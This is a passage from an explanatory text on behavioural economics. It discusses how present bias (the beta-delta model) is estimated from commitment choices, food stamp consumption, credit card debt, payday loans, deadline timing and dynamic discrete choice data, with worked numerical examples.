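A sophisticated person would now rather stay free than commit to a fixed amount. Without a commitment, the person puts in too little effort on both kinds of day, but can do more when effort is easier. In this example, a fixed commitment is better only if the standard deviation of the extra discomfort is less than 1 − β. The standard deviation is 0.3, and 1 − β is 0.2.

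A minimum requirement works better because it leaves the person free to do more on good days. John mentions a theoretical result by Amador and colleagues, in which the best contract for people who value both commitment and flexibility sets a minimum amount to save each period. But in the example, even the best minimum gains only 0.01 over free choice. A small fee, or the trouble of arranging the contract, would deter the person.

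### Acceptance, refusal and price

Refusing a commitment device is very weak evidence about β, though it is stronger evidence if the device is cheap, the future is predictable and the stakes are high. Someone who refuses under those conditions is unlikely to have a strong present bias and know about it, but could have one without knowing.

Acceptance of a commitment contract is more informative when the researcher also offers the opposite contract, as Carrera and colleagues did, or measures impatience separately, as Kaur and colleagues did. Even so, people can accept one after careful thought without being sophisticated. Zhang and Greiner cite Laibson's argument that naive people may adopt commitments based on past experience. Someone might notice that they save more when money goes straight into a locked account, and keep using the account without concluding that they are present-biased.

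Measuring willingness to pay for commitment helps exclude people who are indifferent or who accept out of politeness, but the price they will pay depends on uncertainty as well as β̂. In the effort example, a person who would pay up to 0.02 to fix their effort at 1 has a β̂ of 0.80 if the discomfort is the same every day. If the discomfort varies as in the table, the same price implies a β̂ of 0.64. The price doesn't depend on their actual β, because people pay to prevent the lapses they expect. To estimate β, a researcher must also observe what people do when they are free to choose on the day.

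## Spending, borrowing and deadlines outside the laboratory

Records of what people eat, what they owe and when they finish their work show choices people made freely, often with higher stakes than an experiment can offer. But they rarely show what the same people had planned, so researchers usually have to infer β from patterns that a constant discount rate would not produce.

### Food at the end of the month

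Food stamps are an American government benefit that low-income households can spend only on food. Shapiro (2003), in *Is there a Daily Discount Rate?*, examined how much recipients ate as the month went on. The figures here come from this working paper; the study appeared in a journal in 2005. The main data are from a 1989 to 1991 national survey that recorded what people ate on up to three days and when their household last received food stamps.

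Calorie intake fell by 0.45 per cent for each day since the food stamps arrived, or by 0.40 per cent after adjusting for age, sex, race and height. The total decline over the month was between 10 and 15 per cent. In a separate survey, the market value of the food that households used fell faster, by 0.73 per cent a day, because they switched to cheaper food.

Suppose the utility of a day's food is the logarithm of the calories in it, and stored food earns no interest. An exponential discounter then eats δ times as much each day as the day before. A daily fall of 0.4 per cent implies a δ of 0.996, which sounds patient, but over a year it compounds to

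0.996³⁶⁵ = 0.23.

Someone with this discount factor would rather have $24 today than $100 in a year, and would take 7 cents today instead of $100 in five years.

In the beta-delta model, with logarithmic utility and δ at 1, a person who has n days left after today eats a share

1/(1 + βn)

of the remaining food. If β is 1, this is an equal share for each day. If β is 0.9 and nine days remain after today, the person eats 11 per cent of the food instead of 10 per cent. They overeat slightly every day, so less and less is left. Naive and sophisticated people behave identically in this case, so the pattern provides no evidence about β̂.

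Shapiro reports that a β of 0.91 fits the decline. But under the formula above, which follows from Shapiro's equations, a β of 0.91 gives a decline of about 0.9 per cent a day over a 30-day month. The observed decline of 0.4 per cent a day suggests a weaker bias, with a β of about 0.96. With either value, a small present bias can explain a decline that would otherwise require an implausibly high annual discount rate.

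An exponential discounter with a reasonable δ could also eat less each day as the month went on, if they cared little about when they ate. With an annual δ of 0.8, they would have to care so little that they would eat 67 per cent more on Tuesday than on Monday if Tuesday's food were 10 per cent cheaper. Such people would not mind having less food at the end of the month, but food stamp recipients apparently did. In a Maryland survey, the share who would accept less than $50 immediately instead of $50 in a month was seven percentage points higher in the fourth week after receiving stamps than in the first.

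Shapiro also tested several other explanations:

- **Spoiled food:** households that shopped at least once a week showed larger declines than those that shopped less often.
- **Competition within the household:** people living alone showed a similar decline, though the estimate was imprecise.
- **Theft:** losses averaged only about 0.01 per cent of benefits a day.
- **Help from friends:** people were no more likely to eat in other people's homes late in the month.

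A shortage of cash alone does not explain the pattern, because someone with a β of 1 who could not borrow would still spread the food evenly. Uncertainty about the coming weeks would also be a reason to save food.

Poor budgeting is harder to rule out, because people who misjudge how long their food will last also eat too much early on and run short later. Shapiro tested only one version of this explanation, that people undervalue food stamps compared with cash. If that were the cause, households whose stamps covered all their food should have shown a much smaller decline, but the difference was small and not statistically significant.

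Shapiro also found more direct evidence of impatience. Maryland respondents who would accept less than $50 immediately were about seven percentage points more likely to have skipped meals in the previous month for lack of food or money. Only 9 per cent of all respondents had done so. Hunger might have caused the impatience, but the link remained after Shapiro adjusted for how many food stamps respondents had left. They could still have been short of cash for other reasons.

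The decline does little harm if the model is right. Assuming logarithmic utility, Shapiro calculates that eating unevenly over the month harms a household as much as losing about 15 cents' worth of food. Even recipients who understood their bias would therefore have little reason to commit themselves against it.

### Card debt and retirement wealth

Many American households borrow on credit cards at high interest while owning houses and pensions worth several years' income. In *A Debt Puzzle*, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2001) considered whether ordinary reasons could explain this without present bias. These reasons included incomes that rise with age, temporary losses of income, and wealth that is hard to turn into cash.

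Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, used surveys of household finances from 1995 to 2013 to study households that had a credit card and whose head had finished high school but had no college degree. For each of four age groups, they calculated the share of households that carried card debt from month to month, the average debt, and the average wealth of households with and without such debt.

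Laibson and colleagues then simulated 10,000 households that face uncertain income, can borrow on credit cards at 11 per cent after inflation, and can put money into an illiquid asset. The asset provides benefits worth 5 per cent of its value each year, much as a house provides shelter, but withdrawing money early is costly. They looked for the values of β, δ and risk aversion that made the simulated households most like the real ones.

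The best fit had a β of 0.53 (standard error 0.11) and an annual δ of 0.99. With β fixed at 1, the best-fitting δ was 0.96. The table compares the two versions with some of the survey data.

| | Ages 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with card debt: survey | 64% | 63% | 59% | 50% |
| Model with β = 0.53 | 61% | 59% | 52% | 48% |
| Model with β = 1 | 31% | 29% | 30% | 26% |
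| Wealth of those in debt, in years of income: survey | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Model with β = 0.53 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Model with β = 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

A simplified calculation shows why a single discount factor does badly. Suppose an extra dollar of spending is equally valuable in every year. Borrowing $100 at 11 per cent means repaying $111 next year, so an exponential discounter borrows only if 111δ is below 100, which requires a δ below 0.90. Buying $100 of the illiquid asset brings $5 a year from next year on, which is worth

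5(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 5δ/(1 − δ).

This exceeds $100 only if δ is above 0.95. No single δ makes both choices attractive, although some patient people will still borrow when they temporarily lose income.

With β at 0.53 and δ at 0.99, the person values the $111 repayment at only about $58, so they borrow. They still value the benefits of the illiquid asset at about $260, so they also invest. In the simulations, households usually invest and borrow at different times. They put money away after a good year, then overspend and use the card.

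Data on card debt mainly determine the estimate of β, because borrowing brings forward spending from the near future, while data on accumulated wealth mainly determine the estimate of δ, because the benefits of wealth last for decades. However, a higher δ can partly make up for a lower β. When Laibson and colleagues left out the card debt data, they estimated β at 0.76, and the model predicted too little borrowing. Leaving out the wealth data instead gave a β of 0.48, and the model predicted too little saving.

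The strongest alternative explanation is that interest rates can make both borrowing and investing attractive. In a 2014 model by Greg Kaplan and Giovanni Violante, card debt costs 6 per cent and illiquid wealth returns 6.29 per cent. At those rates, the simplified calculation makes both attractive for any δ between about 0.941 and 0.943. When Laibson and colleagues used similar rates in their own model, they estimated a β of 1.04 and a δ of 0.95.

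Laibson and colleagues reply that card borrowing is more expensive than Kaplan and Violante assume. Their 11 per cent rate comes from Federal Reserve data, minus inflation and an allowance for debts that bankrupt households never repay. Kaplan and Violante instead chose a borrowing rate that made their model match the amount people borrowed. Laibson and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a household with a β of 1 might borrow and invest in the same way if it wrongly expected its house to return nearly 11 per cent.

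The value of 0.53 is also less certain than the evidence that some present bias improves the fit. Under other assumptions, Laibson and colleagues obtained values of β from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. In an earlier version, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2007) estimated a short-run discount rate of 40 per cent a year, but only 15 per cent when they estimated risk aversion at the same time. A formal test rejected the 2023 model both with and without present bias, though it fit the data much better with present bias.

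The β estimate of 0.53 is also not directly comparable with the estimates from experiments. Each period in the model lasts a year, so β separates this year from next year, whereas the experiments in Nairobi and with paid work suggest that the present lasts only hours. Laibson and colleagues chose the long period to make the computation manageable and expect that shorter periods would give an estimate closer to 1.

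### Borrowers' forecasts

In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman compared payday loan customers' forecasts of whether they would borrow again with what they then did. The customers all used one lender, and payday loans are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Neither the food stamp study nor the life-cycle study shows what people expected to do.

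Both a naive present-biased person and someone who budgets badly would expect to repay soon and then fail to. But only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, while the rest were right on average. They may have learned from experience, but people who repay quickly never become experienced borrowers, so the groups may also differ in other ways.

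These borrowers' accurate forecasts are consistent with both sophisticated present bias and a β of 1, since someone without present bias who is short of cash every month may also borrow repeatedly and expect to. To distinguish the two, Allcott and colleagues also measured how much borrowers valued a reward for staying out of debt, much as other researchers did with payments for gym visits.

Suppose a borrower is offered $100 for avoiding further debt, and thinks the reward would raise their chance of doing so from 30 to 50 per cent. A time-consistent borrower who is indifferent to risk would value the offer at about $40. If the borrower would give up $50 for it, the extra $10 is a premium that suggests they want help to change their own behavior. Allcott and colleagues found that borrowers would pay a significant premium, and concluded that they see themselves as time inconsistent. A shortage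 of cash does not easily explain this, since the reward goes to people who have managed without another loan and so probably need the money less.

Laibson and colleagues put this study's estimates of β between 0.74 and 0.83. They also cite Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman, who modelled payday borrowing and estimated β at 0.50. Both studies examined the same kind of loan, so the gap suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the researchers' methods and assumptions.

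### Finishing just before a deadline

Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that the timing of a task alone is not enough to identify present bias. Work may pile up before a deadline because present-biased people tend to put off unpleasant tasks, but people may also wait because they hope for a day when the task will be easier.

Suppose a group of people must finish a report on Wednesday, Thursday or Friday. Ten per cent finish on Wednesday, 30 per cent of the rest finish on Thursday, and the remaining 63 per cent of the group finish on Friday. The effort required on any day depends on how busy the person is, and they learn how much it will be only that morning. The table describes two groups, both with δ = 1, that would each produce this pattern.

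| | Time-consistent (β = 1) | Present-biased (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on an easy day (10% chance) | 2 | 2 |
| Effort on a middling day (20% chance) | 16 | 7 |
| Effort on a hard day (70% chance) | 20 | 20 |
| Expected effort if left until Friday | 17.4 | 15.6, which counts for 7.8 |
| Expected effort if put off on Wednesday | 15.6 | 12.5, which counts for 6.3 |

On Thursday, people in both groups work if the day is easy or middling, because the effort is then less than the discounted effort they expect on Friday. On Wednesday they can still hope for an easier Thursday, so they work only if the day is easy. An observer who saw only the completion dates could not tell the groups apart, whether the present-biased people were naive or sophisticated.

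Heidhues and Strack prove a general version of this result. They assume that the net benefit of doing the task is drawn independently each day from the same distribution. Whatever β is, people who have not yet finished then become more likely to finish as the deadline approaches. Any rising pattern of this kind is also compatible with any β and δ if the researcher is free to choose that distribution, so even knowing δ and the exact probability of finishing on each day would not rule out a β of 1. Knowing how much people value still having the chance to do the task later would help, just as measuring the strength of preferences helped with changing tastes in food.

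### Students who set their own deadlines

Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, collected data on more than completion dates. They recruited 278 students at New York University to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words online. Some students had one week to complete a single list for $20, while others had two weeks to complete up to three lists for $15 each. The students could work whenever they liked, but had to finish a list within two hours of opening it or start a new one.

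Some students faced only the final deadline, while others could set earlier, binding deadlines for themselves. Some of the students with three lists had evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them. A self-imposed deadline is a commitment device, but it removes the option to wait for a less busy day.

When students could set deadlines, 31 per cent of those with one list did so. Among those with three lists, 33 to 62 per cent set a deadline for the first, depending on the session. But the deadlines did not help students finish more work.

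| Share of lists completed | One list | Three lists |
|---|---|---|
| Final deadline only | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Imposed deadlines | not tested | 40.6% |
| Option to set deadlines | 57.1% | 36.8% |

With three lists, students who could set their own deadlines completed significantly fewer than those who faced only the final deadline. The difference was not significant with one list.

Bisin and Hyndman attribute this partly to overconfidence. Students with three lists estimated an 83 to 90 per cent chance of finishing them all, but in each group fewer than 40 per cent finished the third. Many made mistakes that were hard to find, and 92 per cent of those who gave up on the first list never attempted the second. Students who began a few hours before a deadline completed the list less than half the time, while those who began a week or more before completed it at least 70 per cent of the time.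 An early deadline therefore left students less time to correct mistakes, whatever their β.

Forgetfulness does not seem to explain why students wanted deadlines. In a further session, Bisin and Hyndman offered daily reminders by email. A quarter of the students refused them when they were free, and nobody would pay $3 for them. When reminders were available, 31 of 39 students set a deadline, compared with 6 of 16 when they were not. Students who wanted deadlines only as reminders should have set fewer of them when the emails were available.

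Bisin and Hyndman identified present-biased students in every group by using survey answers that predicted setting a deadline, such as describing oneself as less conscientious. By this measure, about 42 per cent of the students were present-biased. These students finished later than the others when they had one list, but not when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman suggest that repeated tasks prompt people to control themselves.

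This interpretation depends on treating a wish for deadlines as a sign of present bias. The experiments with gym contracts showed that people also accept commitments by mistake, and here the deadlines were free. Some students may have wanted deadlines only because they thought organised people set them. The comparison for a single list is also weak because it includes only 26 students classified as present-biased.

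### One product, two parameters

Economists often study repeated decisions, such as which brand to buy each week, with dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a person chooses one of several options in each period, considering how the choice will affect later periods. The researcher observes how often people choose each option in each situation, or state, and tries to infer their tastes and discount factors.

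Observed choices alone cannot identify β and δ without further assumptions. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov prove in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a 2020 draft they made public in 2025, that for any β and δ, some set of tastes explains the observed choices exactly. For example, someone who repeatedly buys a cheap brand now and gives up later benefits may be impatient or may just like that brand.

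To make progress, researchers look for something that changes the future consequences of an option but not its immediate appeal. Abbring and colleagues give the example of margarine. The price of a rival brand today helps to predict its future price, which matters to a shopper who may become loyal to whatever they buy now. But it doesn't affect how much they enjoy the brand they are buying. If two situations differ only in this respect, then

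change in log odds = βδ × change in expected future value,

where the log odds are the logarithm of how many times as often people choose the option as some alternative. Suppose people choose the two equally often in one situation but prefer the option three to one in the other. The log odds then differ by ln 3, or 1.10. If the option's expected future value, relative to the alternative's, differs by 2.75, then βδ is 0.4.

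With only two periods, a researcher can learn only the product βδ, which is the weight on the second period. With three, choices in the first period also reflect consequences in the third, which have a weight of βδ². If β is 0.8 and δ is 0.5, the weights on the second and third periods are 0.40 and 0.20. If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.8, they are 0.40 and 0.32. To separate β from δ, researchers therefore need to measure how strongly the third period affects choices in the first.

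Abbring and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, two suitable comparisons narrow the possible pairs of β and δ to a finite number, sometimes to one. In this sense, they call the parameters formally identified. The proof assumes that people are sophisticated and does not readily extend to partial naivety.

The proof also assumes that the researcher knows the exact probability of each choice. To see what happens with limited data, Abbring and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with a million people making choices over three periods, with β at 0.8 and δ at 0.5. The estimates of β and δ varied widely, but their product stayed close to 0.40. When they fixed β at 1, they estimated δ at 0.40.

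A researcher who assumes exponential discounting may therefore report a precise but misleading δ. Abbring and colleagues cite an earlier study of margarine purchases that assumed a β of 1 and estimated a weekly δ of 0.41. At that rate, an outcome two months away would count for less than a thousandth of its value. If δ is really close to 1, the estimate implies a β of about 0.41. But the estimate would also be low if shoppers gave little thought to which brand they would buy next week.

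The life-cycle study separates the parameters better because retirement wealth reflects benefits over decades, and a small change in δ has a large effect when compounded for that long. It also assumes a particular form of utility, while Abbring and colleagues allow any form.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for choices that reflect preference reversals more directly, such as locking away savings for no immediate benefit, though such choices can also be mistakes.
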